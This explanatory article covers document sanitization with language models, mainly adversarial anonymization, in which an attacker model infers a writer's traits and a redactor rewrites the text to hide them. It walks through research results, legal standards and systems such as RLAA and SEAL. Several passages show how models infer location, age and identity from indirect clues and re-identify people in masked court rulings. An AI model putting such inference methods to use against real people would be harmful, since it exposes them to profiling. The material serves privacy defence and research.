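# Language Models as Both Redactor and Attacker in Document Sanitization

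## What is document sanitization, and why is removing names not enough?

Document sanitization means changing a document so that it can be shared without revealing protected information. Hospitals do it to medical notes before outside researchers read them, and courts do it to rulings before publication. For a long time people did this work by hand. *The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) reports that German courts, where staff still remove personal details manually, publish only about 2% of their rulings.

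Software has done part of the work of document sanitization since the 1990s. A newer method uses two language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret writing. One model, the redactor, removes or rewrites revealing passages, and the other, the attacker, tries to recover what the redactor hid. When the attacker's guesses guide repeated rewriting, the method is called adversarial anonymization. This extra work is needed because a text can still point to one person after every name is removed.

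### One sentence, treated six ways

Writers on the subject use their terms loosely, but Ochs and Habernal distinguish them. *Redaction*, in the narrow sense, deletes the sensitive words. *Masking* replaces them with a meaningless symbol. *Replacement by tags* substitutes a label naming the type of information removed, and *pseudonymization* substitutes an invented detail of the same type. These four are techniques, whereas *de-identification* and *anonymization* are standards for the finished text. De-identification comes from US health law and allows a low risk that someone identifies the person. Anonymization under EU law requires that nobody can reasonably do so.

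| Treatment | Result |
|---|---|
| Original (invented) | Marta Olden, born in 1972 and a train driver in Ostby, rang the clinic on 4 March 2025 about her second seizure. |
| Redaction | , born in and a train driver in , rang the clinic on about her second seizure. |
| Masking | ████, born in ████ and a train driver in ████, rang the clinic on ████ about her second seizure. |
| Tags | PERSON, born in DATE and a train driver in LOCATION, rang the clinic on DATE about her second seizure. |
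| Pseudonymization | Clara Benning, born in 1968 and a train driver in Molby, rang the clinic on 19 June 2025 about her second seizure. |
| De-identification (by the US list) | A train driver, born in 1972, rang the clinic in 2025 about her second seizure. |
| Anonymization (plausibly) | A patient rang a clinic about a recurring symptom. |

A redactor model can do any of this and can also rephrase whole passages, so it does more than redaction in the narrow sense. "Pseudonymization" also has a legal meaning. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the data holder may keep a separate key that links each substitute to the real person, whereas Ochs and Habernal use the word for substitution without keeping a key.

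A file can also leak text that has been redacted on the page. Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022) found in *Story Beyond the Eye* that two of 11 PDF redaction tools left the words under the black box, where anyone could copy them. The other nine preserved character positions that can help an attacker work out a redacted name.

### How ordinary details single someone out

The first four treatments all leave "train driver" and "her" in place. Both are *quasi-identifiers*, which identify someone only in combination with other details, whereas a *direct identifier*, such as a full name or an email address, identifies one person by itself.

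The effect of combining them is easy to work out. Suppose Ostby has 20,000 residents, half of them women, spread evenly over 80 years of birth, and suppose one resident in 500 drives trains. Sex alone leaves 10,000 candidates, year of birth alone leaves 250, and occupation alone leaves 40. If the three traits are independent of one another, the expected number of residents with all three is

20,000 × 1/2 × 1/80 × 1/500 = 0.25.

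So a random combination of these traits will usually match nobody in town. But the clinic's sentence describes a real resident, so at least one person matches. The chance that none of the other 19,999 residents also matches is (1 − 1/80,000)^19,999, or about 78%, so Marta is probably the only match.

The assumption that job, sex and birth year are independent is weak. The 40 drivers are all of working age, so they have perhaps 45 possible birth years instead of 80. If 20 of them are women, the chance that Marta is the only woman among them born in 1972 drops to about 65%. If only four are women, which is closer to the actual proportion in many countries, the chance rises to about 93%. Correlations can raise or lower the figure, and they most expose people who are unusual for their group.

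Making details less specific reduces the risk. Under the original assumptions, writing "born in the 1970s" multiplies the expected matches by ten, to 2.5, and cuts the chance that Marta is the only match to about 8%. Removing the town also helps if the reader can't work it out, but here the reader probably can, since most patients of a clinic live near it.

For tables, the formal version of this remedy is *k-anonymity*, which requires each person's record to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. With k = 5, the clinic would coarsen ages, places and jobs until every patient shared a description with at least four others. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) restates a known weakness of this criterion. If everyone in the group shares the sensitive trait, an attacker learns it without finding the right row. For example, if all five matching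 patients have had seizures, someone who knows Marta is one of them learns that she has had seizures too. Free text is harder to anonymize because it has no fixed set of columns to coarsen, and almost any phrase can reveal who it is about.

### Entity masking, and the comment it misses

Most document sanitization software relies on *entity masking*, which finds names, places, dates and similar items and covers them. One example is Presidio, a widely used open-source tool from Microsoft. Its *Presidio Analyzer* runs a set of recognizers over the text, each responsible for one or more kinds of item. Some match fixed patterns, such as the layout of a phone number. Others use named entity recognition, in which a trained model labels words as people, places or organizations. Presidio also uses nearby words as context, and checksums to test whether a string of digits could be a valid number of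 its type. The Analyzer reports the type and position of each item it finds, and a second component replaces, deletes or encrypts that text.

This works well on text with a recognizable form and is faster than redacting by hand, but it makes mistakes. Microsoft cautions that a driver's license number could be any nine-digit number, so the tool may flag harmless ones. Ochs and Habernal note that Presidio does not track different mentions of the same person through a document, so it may treat them inconsistently.

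Better recognizers would fix some of that. They would not help with an example from Staab and colleagues, a comment whose writer calls "this left shark thing" hilarious and mentions having walked over to see it live after final exams. The left shark was a much-mocked dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, which took place in Glendale, Arizona. Anyone who knows this from outside the document can infer that the writer was living in Glendale. Presidio has nothing to redact, because no word in the comment is a place name. Microsoft defines an entity as a span of text that can "directly identify an individual", which "left shark" cannot do. An administrator could add the phrase to Presidio's deny list, a list of terms that the tool always flags, but would first have to know that it gives away a city.

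Ages leak in the same way. Staab and colleagues describe a writer who mentions being nine when the first iPhone came out and being 25 now. Redacting the 25 does little to hide the writer's age, because a reader who knows the phone came out in 2007 can still work out the writer's birth year to within a year or so.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested how well nine language models could infer personal traits from Reddit comments. They collected 520 public profiles containing 5,814 comments and labelled by hand what the comments revealed about eight traits, including age, location, income and occupation. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, matched the human label on its first guess 85.5% of the time and within three guesses 95.2% of the time. It did so at about a hundredth of the cost of the human labellers, who could also search the web and see which forums the comments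 came from, while GPT-4 could not. These scores measure agreement with the human labels, which may be wrong for some writers.

The same team then masked every place, age, date, organization and number that a commercial tool from Microsoft could detect, and ran GPT-4 again. Its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Masking helped mostly in the easy cases, cutting accuracy by 41 percentage points where the writer had stated the trait more or less outright, but by fewer than eight on the labels that human readers had found hardest. This is roughly what the left shark comment suggests, since the tool doesn't remove details that people only imply. GPT-4 is now an old model, and later attackers are stronger.

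Correctly guessing someone's town and age also makes it easier to identify them. *Beyond Memorization* cites a finding by the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney that a few attributes, such as location, gender and date of birth, uniquely identify half of the US population.

### What an attacker may be after

Whether a sanitized text is safe depends on what someone wants from it, and four aims recur in the literature.

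- **A trait.** The attacker wants to know that the writer is a woman, lives in Ostby or earns little. Guessing a trait that the text does not state is *attribute inference*. It requires no name, and it is what Staab and colleagues measured.
- **A name.** Linking a sanitized text to a particular named person is *re-identification*. In a Swiss experiment that Ochs and Habernal describe, researchers gave GPT-4 masked court rulings along with relevant news articles, and it named the right person in five cases out of seven, though the articles had already made those names public.
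- **The text under a mask.** Here the attacker wants the exact words that the redactor covered. In another experiment that Ochs and Habernal review, a small language model that had trained on the original documents filled in masked personal names with up to 18% accuracy. Models that had trained only on cleaned copies scored zero.
- **A confidential fact.** This may have nothing to do with identity: a price, say, or an unrepaired security flaw. It may also be something about a person whom the attacker has already recognized. Marta's shift supervisor needs no help working out who the train driver is and would learn only about the seizures.

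Defending against one of these aims can leave a document exposed to the others. Tags hide the name "Marta Olden" completely but do not conceal her occupation. Cutting the words "about her second seizure" protects the medical fact even from the supervisor, who would still recognize her but would learn only that she rang a clinic. However, that cut also removes the reason a medical researcher would want the sentence. A document's *utility* is how much of its value for its intended readers survives sanitization, and nearly every choice in this field sacrifices some of it.

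### What the law asks for

In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives hospitals, insurers and similar holders of medical records two ways to show that a document no longer identifies a patient. The simpler one, Safe Harbor, requires removing 18 kinds of identifier. The list, in the eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, includes names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, every part of a date except the year, and places smaller than a state. The first three digits of a ZIP code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. The last item is any other "unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". The holder must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.

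The alternative is expert determination, in which a person with statistical training concludes and documents that the risk of an anticipated recipient identifying the patient is very small, even with the help of other reasonably available information. Both routes leave some risk even when applied properly, according to government guidance summarized in JD Supra's *OCR Releases De-Identification Guidance*.

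Applying the Safe Harbor list to Marta's sentence removes her name, the town, and the day and month of the call. It leaves her sex, year of birth and occupation, the three traits used in the calculation for Ostby. "Female train driver" could fall under the list's catch-all category, but deciding that takes the kind of judgment a list is supposed to make unnecessary.

The GDPR has no such list. It covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, and a person counts as identifiable if someone could pick them out by "means reasonably likely to be used". Information that can't be linked to a person by such means is anonymous, and the regulation doesn't apply to it. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) gives the most detailed official interpretation of that phrase. It is a draft that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators,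 released for public comment in July 2026. The means it describes range from reading the document to searching the web to very complex analysis, and they include hiring someone else to do the work. The chance of identification need not be zero, but it must be insignificant in practice, for instance because the attempt would take disproportionate time, cost and labor. The board warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motive. It also expects AI agents to further reduce the time and cost of such attempts.

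Under the draft, whether a text counts as anonymous also depends on who holds it. A press release has to withstand attempts by investigative journalists to identify people, because journalists are among its intended readers. A hospital's excerpts may be anonymous in the hands of an independent research institute but remain personal data for the hospital. Ochs and Habernal cite legal scholars who found that court rulings became useless when anonymized against an adversary who already had the originals. The 2026 draft eases this difficulty, because a recipient with no realistic way to get the originals does not have to be treated as that adversary.

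The board proposes three criteria for testing a dataset: no record is unique, nobody can link a record to information about the same person elsewhere, and nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference about an individual. Inferences from general knowledge do not violate the third criterion. One way to check where an inference comes from is to remove the person's record, sanitize the data again and see whether the inference can still be drawn. If it can, it came from facts about people in general. For example, a reader needs Marta's record to learn that she has seizures, but can conclude from medical literature that seizures may end her driving career.

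The GDPR's definition of personal data looks likely to last for now. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed to keep it in their position on a wider rewrite of the bloc's digital rules, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. However, the range of means reasonably likely to be used to identify someone grows as technology improves. The board holds that anonymous data becomes personal again if the chance of identification stops being insignificant, and it advises holders to reassess from time to time. A hospital can reassess records on its own servers and withdraw them if the answer changes, but it cannot withdraw a transcript that strangers have already downloaded.

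## How do a redactor model and an attacker model work together?

A data holder who cannot take a text back after release has good reason to attack it first. Adversarial anonymization makes that attack part of the editing. Staab and colleagues presented the method at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations. *Look Twice before You Leap*, a 2025 paper that modifies the method, calls it the prevailing approach.

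### The loop

The process starts with a text, t₀, and a list of traits to protect, such as the writer's age, location and occupation. Each round i then goes as follows.

1. The attacker reads the current text, tᵢ, and tries to infer every trait on the list. Aᵢ is the set of inferences it makes.
2. If Aᵢ is empty, the loop stops and tᵢ is the sanitized text.
3. Otherwise the redactor takes tᵢ and Aᵢ together and rewrites the passages that gave the traits away. This produces tᵢ₊₁, which goes back to the attacker.
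4. The loop also stops after a fixed number of rounds, whatever the attacker can still infer.

In short, Aᵢ = attacker(tᵢ) and tᵢ₊₁ = redactor(tᵢ, Aᵢ).

Ordinary language models can play both roles by following written instructions, without special training. Staab and colleagues tell the attacker that it is an expert investigator playing a guessing game about the author of some Reddit comments. For each trait, the attacker writes out its reasoning, gives three ranked guesses, and rates its certainty from 1 (a guess from bias alone) to 5 (clear evidence in the text). They tell the redactor to change as little as possible and to generalize without inventing anything. It may change "my husband and I" to "my partner and I" or just "I", but not to "my wife and I".

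The redactor needs the attacker's reasoning more than its guess. The guess "South Africa" shows that something in the text gives away the country, but not what. In one of the team's synthetic examples, a school principal praises Belgian beer and uses the word "yebo". The attacker identified the word as Zulu for "yes", and the redactor changed it to "indeed". On the same text, Microsoft's masking tool covered "Belgian" and "afternoon" but left "yebo". People can read the reasoning too, so a data holder could follow the rounds and decide when the text is safe enough.

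Both models see only tᵢ, never the earlier versions. An attacker that had seen t₀ would be a poor substitute for a stranger who has only the published text. It might keep naming the right city because it had read the name two rounds earlier, and the redactor would then cut harmless words to stop it. Old inferences would also make the redactor search for phrases it had already removed. However, the redactor cannot check its work against the original, so small losses of meaning can build up. Some later systems do use the original. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), an auditor model compares the attacker's guesses on the rewrite with its guesses on the original.

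The stopping rule is harder to apply in practice because the prompt asks for three guesses whatever the text contains, so the attacker seldom returns none. Staab and colleagues suggest stopping when the attacker's certainty falls to about 2, since further rounds gained little after that. Half of its guesses were already at 2 or below after one round. The data holder often knows the true traits and can also check whether the guesses are right.

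### One invented post, two rounds

Suppose a primary-school teacher in Edinburgh wants to hide her city, job and age. Her post, t₀, and the attacker's answers are invented.

> Twelve years in this job and I still jump when the gun goes off at one. My Primary 4s think it's hilarious. At least it was clear today, because the haar has ruined every sports day since the trams came back.

*Round 1.* The attacker reasons that Edinburgh Castle fires a gun at one o'clock on most days, and that trams returned to Edinburgh in 2014 after more than half a century. It guesses Edinburgh, with certainty 5. "Primary 4" is the Scottish name for a class of seven- and eight-year-olds, so the writer is a teacher, certainty 5 again. Twelve years of work after a degree suggest someone in her mid-thirties or older, certainty 3. The redactor generalizes each of these clues, which gives t₁:

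> Years in this job and I still jump at the same loud noise every day. The kids think it's hilarious. At least it was clear today, because the haar has ruined every sports day for ages.

The word "haar" is still in the text. The attacker could make its inference from the gun and the trams while they were there, so it never flagged "haar" to the redactor.

*Round 2.* With the gun gone, the attacker turns to "haar", a word for sea fog on the North Sea coast of Scotland and northern England. It guesses Edinburgh, then Aberdeen, then Dundee, with certainty 3. "The kids" and "sports day" still suggest a teacher, certainty 4. For age it has only the word "years", and it rates that guess 1. The redactor produces t₂:

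> After years in this job, I still jump at the same loud noise every day. Everyone around me thinks it's hilarious. At least it was clear today, since the weather has been ruining every outdoor event for ages.

A third attack would probably produce only low-certainty guesses, such as "somewhere in Britain". The post is also much duller, so people who want to talk about Edinburgh or teaching would scroll past it.

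Strong clues can hide weaker ones, which is one reason to run more than one round. Another is that the attacker's guesses are erratic. In a synthetic example from Staab and colleagues, a 45-year-old reminisces about high school in the 1980s. The attacker's three guesses at the writer's age were 43, 44 and 45 on the original, then 38, 40 and 42 after one round of edits. After the second round they were 42, 45 and 48, so the attacker recovered the right age even though the text contained less information than before. All three versions mentioned neon windbreakers and shoulder pads, and the guesses dropped to around 30 only when the redactor removed them.

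### The first test

Staab and colleagues tried the loop on the Reddit profiles they had collected for *Beyond Memorization*. They kept the 426 profiles of up to 1,000 tokens (about 700 words), with 772 human labels that the labellers had been reasonably sure of. The labels cover the same eight traits as before, including sex, education, relationship status and place of birth. Each method sanitized the profiles, and GPT-4 then tried to infer the traits from the resulting text.

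| Text that the attacker read | Attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original comments | 86.7% |
| After masking with Microsoft's Azure tool | 66.3% |
| After three rounds with GPT-4 in both roles | 45.3% |
| After five rounds with GPT-4 in both roles | 41.6% |

The loop also did less damage to the text than masking did. The utility score, which runs from 0 to 1, is the average of readability, preserved meaning (both judged by GPT-4) and word overlap with the original. Azure's output scored 0.76, and GPT-4's text still scored higher after five rounds. A paraphrasing model, which rewords everything without looking for clues, lowered utility a lot and hardly reduced the attacker's accuracy.

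GPT-4 was the redactor, the attacker in the loop and the final examiner, which could make the redaction look more effective than it was. The team therefore repeated the final attack with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The three examiners' results were close through four rounds. In the fifth, GPT-4's result overstated the protection by about four percentage points, so the 41.6% is better read as a figure in the mid-forties. Weaker examiners, such as GPT-3.5, found clearly less leakage in the same texts.

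The models are old, and nobody can repeat the experiment exactly because the Reddit profiles are private and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists the GPT-4 version the team used as shut down in 2026. The team did see much the same pattern on two public sets of synthetic comments. The test still supports the comparison between methods facing one attacker, but a data holder can't use it to estimate how often a current attacker would succeed.

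The loop helps most with location. After three rounds the attacker could still infer about 45% of the location labels, but its guesses were imprecise.

| Attacker's accuracy on location | Country | State | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Azure's tool | 59.2% | 14.3% | 24.6% |
| After one GPT-4 round | 61.8% | 9.5% | 6.8% |
| After two rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 4.1% |
| After three rounds | 46.1% | 0% | 1.3% |

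For countries, one round did slightly worse than masking, and the third round changed nothing. A country is hard to hide because spelling, slang and everyday topics are all clues to it. But hiding the city hinders an attacker who wants a name far more, because a town the size of Ostby leaves 20,000 candidates while a country leaves millions.

The team read all 23 cases in which the attacker was still confident (certainty 4 or 5) after three rounds of redaction. Ten concerned sex, seven relationship status, five education and one occupation. With few exceptions, the trait was central to the text's subject, such as bearing a child, recent dates from an app or a student's course load. A human editor could not have hidden those traits either without removing much of what the writer wanted to say.

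The results were more mixed on medical text. The team took 1,000 medical board exam questions, which describe patients and state their age and sex outright, and measured utility by whether GPT-4o could still answer them. One round of the loop did almost no better than Azure's masking. GPT-4o answered 85.4% of the original questions correctly, 81.5% after masking and 81.4% after one round, while the attacker's accuracy was 64.1% after masking and 63.1% after one round. A second round lowered the attacker's accuracy to 52.3%, but also lowered the share of correct answers to 77.6%.

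### What the attacker's feedback adds

One experiment tested whether the redactor would do as well alone. GPT-4 rewrote the profiles five times with the same instructions but without the attacker's inferences. After five rounds, attack accuracy was about 10 points higher on these texts than on those from the full loop. Five rounds without the attacker also protected the profiles less than two rounds of the full loop did, and preserved less of the text.

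That result is slightly odd because GPT-4 played both roles, so the redactor had the same information about Zulu and the Super Bowl as the attacker. The gain seems to come from asking for the guess separately, probably because a model told to anonymize a text looks for things that resemble personal details, while a model told to guess the city has to connect "left shark" with Glendale.

A small master's thesis suggests that a more elaborate attacker doesn't improve redaction. *LLM-Based Adversarial Text Anonymization* (Ebrahimi, 2026) compared four attacker designs on 100 synthetic profiles, with GPT-4o in both roles and two rounds of editing. One design looked only for explicit evidence, and the others also searched for clues in writing style, in the same prompt or in a second one. Before editing, the attacker's three guesses included the right answer 37–39% of the time. After editing, they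 included it 24–27% of the time under every design. None of the differences between designs was statistically significant, though a test on 100 profiles could easily have missed a modest difference. Ebrahimi thinks the redactor is the limiting factor, since it edits individual phrases and cannot do much about patterns that run through a whole text.

### Human readers, model size and cost

In the human study, 50 native English speakers rated 200 sanitized synthetic comments. Half came from Azure's tool and half from the first three rounds of the GPT-4 loop. Five people rated each comment, reading the sanitized version first and then the original.

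| Average rating (0 to 1) | Azure's tool | GPT-4 loop |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Keeps the original meaning | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Typical of an online comment | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Usable in place of the original | 0.37 | 0.93 |

The score for preserved meaning fell from 0.79 after the first round to 0.67 after the third. Some of the gap between the methods comes from the team's choice to replace each item that Azure found with a row of asterisks. Tags or invented substitutes would surely have read better. Testing on forum comments also favors a method that writes fluent prose. Staab and colleagues accept that masking may suit legal documents and patient records, because the holder can be sure that the software covered words and changed nothing else.

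Larger models did better in both roles. In the Qwen family, five open models from 4 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), each size gave more protection for the same loss of utility than the one below it. Llama 3.1 70B, also an open model, came close to GPT-4. A data holder can run an open model on its own machines and so avoid sending the unsanitized text to an outside company. An 8-billion-parameter attacker trained on examples from the 70B model performed nearly as well as the larger model. A small redactor trained the same way made edits that were too cautious to improve on what the 70B model achieves in one round. Later work such as *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation* (2025) trains one small model for both jobs.

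Staab and colleagues are somewhat reassured that the models that make attacks more dangerous also make better redactors. That reassurance holds only at the time of editing, because later attackers will be better while the published text stays the same.

The team put the cost of one round on a comment of about 100 tokens at less than $0.035 with the most expensive model they tried, and about $0.0004 with the smallest Llama 3.1 model. At the prices of the time, five rounds on a million such comments would cost up to $175,000 with the most expensive model, or about $2,000 with the small Llama.

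### Correct guesses that rest on stereotype

After five rounds, the attacker still guessed correctly 41.6% of the time, but it rated more than 80% of its guesses at certainty 1 or 2, meaning that the text gave little or no evidence for them. Accuracy falls to 19% if only guesses of certainty 2 or higher count, and to 7.7% with a cut-off of 3.

Sex accounts for much of the difference. After five rounds, the attacker guessed the writer's sex 216 times. Only 11 of those guesses had a certainty of 3 or more, and all 11 were right. Guesses with certainty 2 were right 69% of the time, and those with certainty 1 about 66%. Roughly 147 guesses about sex were correct, close to half of the 320 or so correct guesses on all eight traits. If two thirds of the writers were men, always guessing "male" would do about as well.

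Two examples from Staab and colleagues show why a single cut-off isn't enough to decide whether a text is anonymized. In a synthetic post about a bad haircut, the redactor had removed every sign of the writer's sex. The attacker reported no evidence but correctly guessed "male". In the other example, someone writes about what shade of lipstick she likes to wear. The redactor had again removed all mention of her sex, but the attacker guessed it correctly from the topic. Staab and colleagues class both guesses as bias and leave open whether such texts count as anonymized.

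The two cases seem different, though. The attacker would probably have guessed "male" for the haircut writer without reading the post, but its guess about the lipstick writer depends on the post. The lipstick topic is evidence of gender, even if it isn't proof, and would be useful to an advertiser or harasser compiling a list of women. Counting every correct guess as a redaction failure includes both cases, while counting only confident guesses includes neither.

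*Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) credits the attacker only with the confidence it gains over a guess made without the document. By that measure, the lipstick post leaks something and the haircut post leaks nothing. The result depends heavily on how good the blind guess is. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) gives the example of an attack that looks like a serious breach against a baseline of 50% but harmless against one of 98%. Staab and colleagues did not run a blind attacker for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the 41.6% came from the texts themselves. That share lies between 7.7% and 41.6%, and is probably not close to either.

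### What the test left out

Staab and colleagues deliberately set writing style aside, arguing that inferences from it are brittle in practice, need training texts, and mostly concern something other than content. Yet style can identify a writer when an attacker already has samples of that person's writing. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the posts of ten bloggers and then tested whether it could tell who had written sanitized versions of their posts. On the originals, its F1, a score out of 100 that balances false matches against missed ones, was 66. Plain paraphrasing lowered it to 37. It fell to 26 when a model first described the blogger's sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation and then rewrote the post to suppress them. Picking one of ten known people is much easier than picking one of millions, so these scores are more useful for ranking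 the defenses than for estimating the danger to an ordinary commenter.

The adversarial loop probably would not have the same effect as Khan and colleagues' rewriting, because its redactor is instructed to change as little as possible. Ebrahimi's results also suggest this. Editing reduced explicit evidence, but clues in writing style persisted more strongly, even when the attacker had named them.

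Content can leak more identifying information than style. *ECHO* (2026) describes an attack that links anonymous peer reviews to submitted papers by content and style. When a language model paraphrased the reviews into neutral academic English, the information available from style dropped from 0.43 to 0.17 bits, while the information from content dropped only from 1.12 to 1.09 bits. The right match was still among the attacker's top ten 49.7% of the time, against 5.3% by chance. Heavy paraphrasing removes much of a writer's style but leaves the subject matter, which the adversarial loop targets.

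The test also gave the attacker no *background knowledge* beyond what GPT-4 had learned in training, and an attacker with more could do better. For example, a colleague who has watched the Edinburgh teacher jump at one o'clock every day would recognize her in t₂, even though it doesn't mention a city, job or gun. Attackers that search the web can gather some background knowledge about strangers.

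The loop also does not guarantee anonymity. It ends when one model, working from one prompt, has no more confident guesses or when it reaches the maximum number of rounds. In either case, a stronger model could still find more in the same text. Staab and colleagues say that their method does not show a text to be truly anonymous against a more capable adversary. They call for work on guarantees, which they note have been hard to provide even for tabular data.

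## What goes wrong in the loop, and how have later systems changed it?

The redactor in the original loop relies almost entirely on the attacker's inferences, so a mistaken or trivial guess leads directly to an edit. With a small model, these edits can ruin a text within a few rounds. A large model makes fewer mistakes, but most people can only use one by sending the private text to the company that runs it. The loop also gives the redactor the same instructions for every text, whether it is a medical note or a joke. Since 2024, researchers have proposed fixes for each of these problems, mostly by adding to the loop rather than replacing it.

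### Edits that aren't worth making

SynthPAI, a public collection of comments by invented people, includes the line "even vending machines are built into apartment walls here", which an attacker can use to guess that the writer lives in Japan. After five rounds, GPT-4o turned it into "vending machines are sometimes built into structures". A smaller model that had learned to anonymize from GPT-4o's examples ended with "things can sometimes be found in unexpected places", which protects the writer but removes almost all of the comment's content.

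Both rewrites come from *Self-Refining Language Model Anonymizers via Adversarial Distillation*, which also reports scores by round. In a test of the smaller model on 723 comments, the attacker's accuracy was 39.1% after one round, 30.2% after two and 26.3% after three. Over the same rounds, a judge model's score for preserved meaning fell from 0.83 to 0.74 to 0.67. The second round therefore lowered the attacker's accuracy by about nine points and the meaning score by 0.09, while the third lowered accuracy by only about four points and the meaning score by 0.07.

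*Look Twice before You Leap* (Duan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares the utility lost in a round of editing, ΔC, with the resulting drop in the attacker's accuracy, ΔP. It proposes that editing stop once the ratio ΔC/ΔP exceeds a limit the data holder accepts. The original loop has no such limit. In late rounds, the text has no real clues left for the attacker, but the attacker usually answers anyway and the redactor keeps editing. The ratio then grows without bound, because ΔC stays positive while ΔP approaches zero.

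The team calls the inferences that cause this *ghost leaks*, which the attacker has either made up or drawn from evidence too slight to matter. Small models seem especially prone to them. The team ran the original loop with Llama 3 8B, an open model that fits on a home computer, on a data scientist's post about working from home in Dublin. The writer had compared a sitting room full of screens to NASA's control centre, and the loop changed this to "the space I'm in now closely resembles a space". Telling the attacker to answer "unknown" when its confidence was low did not prevent this kind of damage.

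Duan and colleagues' system, RLAA (Rational Localized Adversarial Anonymization), puts a third model, the arbitrator, between the attacker and the redactor. Each round has four steps.

1. The attacker lists its inferences and the reasoning behind them.
2. The arbitrator checks each inference against the current text and labels it high, medium, low or invalid.
3. The redactor receives only the inferences above a cut-off and edits the text to block them.
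4. If no inference passes, the loop stops.

The arbitrator assigns a label as a rough stand-in for ΔP instead of calculating a number, because small models handle fine numerical differences badly. One 8-billion-parameter model fills all three roles without extra training, on the theory that a small model is better at checking a specific inference than at producing a good one.

The team tested RLAA on PersonalReddit, which has 525 synthetic conversations labelled with the usual eight traits, and on 885 Reddit posts in which people disclose health conditions. The attacker in the final test was DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an open model with 685 billion parameters. On the unedited texts, it correctly inferred 44.4% of the traits in the conversations and 49.4% of the health conditions in the posts.

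| Model in the loop | Texts | Attacker's accuracy, no arbitrator | With arbitrator | Utility, no arbitrator | With arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Conversations | 19.5% | 21.3% | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3 8B | Health posts | 15.9% | 11.4% | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Conversations | 20.6% | 20.9% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Health posts | 16.6% | 14.3% | 0.91 | 0.91 |

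On the health posts, the arbitrator raised utility and lowered the attacker's accuracy for the small model. On the conversations, it preserved much more utility but let the attacker do slightly better, so some of the inferences it rejected were probably correct. The trade still looks good, since over the whole run the plain Llama loop lost about 1.1 points of utility for each point it took off the attacker's accuracy, while RLAA lost about 0.5.

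DeepSeek had no part in the Llama loop, so this tested the small model against an unfamiliar attacker. GPT-4o, the second evaluator of the Llama results, showed the same pattern. The DeepSeek rows are weaker evidence because DeepSeek edited, attacked and graded the texts itself, but they do suggest that the loop itself causes some of the over-editing and that a bigger model won't fix it.

The team also had people check the arbitrator's judgment. With Llama, the arbitrator passed about 95% of the inferences that people considered genuine leaks, but also 19% of the empty ones. Because empty ones were much more common, they made up about four in ten of those it passed. With Qwen2.5 7B, it missed one genuine leak in seven. In a blind comparison, five people judged 50 samples each and preferred RLAA's text to the plain loop's by 88.4% to 3.6%.

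The data holder has to choose the cut-off, and the choice matters a good deal. The team acted on high and medium labels for the conversations but only on high ones for the health posts, where most people name their condition outright. On the conversations, acting on high labels alone raised the attacker's accuracy to 29.6%. Adding the low labels reduced utility from 0.88 to 0.84 without reducing leakage. Someone with a new kind of document and no labelled examples would have to guess the cut-off. The checking also takes time. On one high-end consumer graphics card, RLAA needed 197 seconds per conversation, compared with 95 for the plain loop.

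### Learning to redact without sending the text away

RLAA improves a small model's behavior by supervising it. The other approach is to train the model, but training data that isn't private is hard to find. Three systems create this data by having large models attack and redact comments by invented people. The small model learns from those exchanges and then handles the real texts on the data holder's own machine. The systems differ mainly in the *training signal*, meaning what the small model gets credit for.

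**SEAL** trains a small model to imitate GPT-4o. The training data comes from GPT-4o acting as attacker, redactor and judge of utility for up to three rounds on comments from 275 SynthPAI profiles, with every intermediate version kept. In the first stage, the small model sees pairs of versions in which the later one leaks less and is at least as useful, and it learns to produce the later from the earlier. It also learns to guess traits and score utility, so that it can later criticize its own rewrites. The second stage uses *preference learning*, in which the model is given two rewrites of one text and learns to make the better one more likely. This stage produced much of the improvement, lowering the attacker's accuracy after one round from 45.8% to 37.9%, while utility fell by two points.

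The main test used 723 comments from 25 profiles the model had never seen. The attacker got 62.5% of traits right on the original comments, 43.4% after the GPT-4o loop (apparently after one round) and 39.1% after one round of SEAL on Llama 3 8B. Utility was 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.93 for SEAL. The small model was therefore about as good as the large one it learned from, and more protective when it ran for longer.

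SEAL did less well on a harder set. Its developers had noticed that some comments kept leaking after six rounds of editing, usually because the clue lay in the whole story rather than in any one phrase, so they had a language model write 500 new texts of that sort. On these, one round of SEAL left the attacker at 60.9%, against 56.8% for GPT-4o, and SEAL needed a second round to get ahead.

The final attacker in these tests was related to GPT-4o, the model whose guesses SEAL trained on. It was GPT-4 according to the paper's main text, but GPT-4.1-mini according to its appendix.

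**AgentStealth** (Shao, Pu and colleagues, 2025) adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards for its attempts. It first improves the loop that produces the training examples. DeepSeek-V3 compares failed and successful rewrites of the same text and writes down general lessons, which the redactor then consults. If utility drops too far in one round, the next prompt includes a warning. Llama 3.1 8B learns both redacting and attacking from the resulting exchanges, then practises against itself through reinforcement learning. Half of its reward depends on whether its own attacker fails to name the true trait, and half on how much of the original wording survives.

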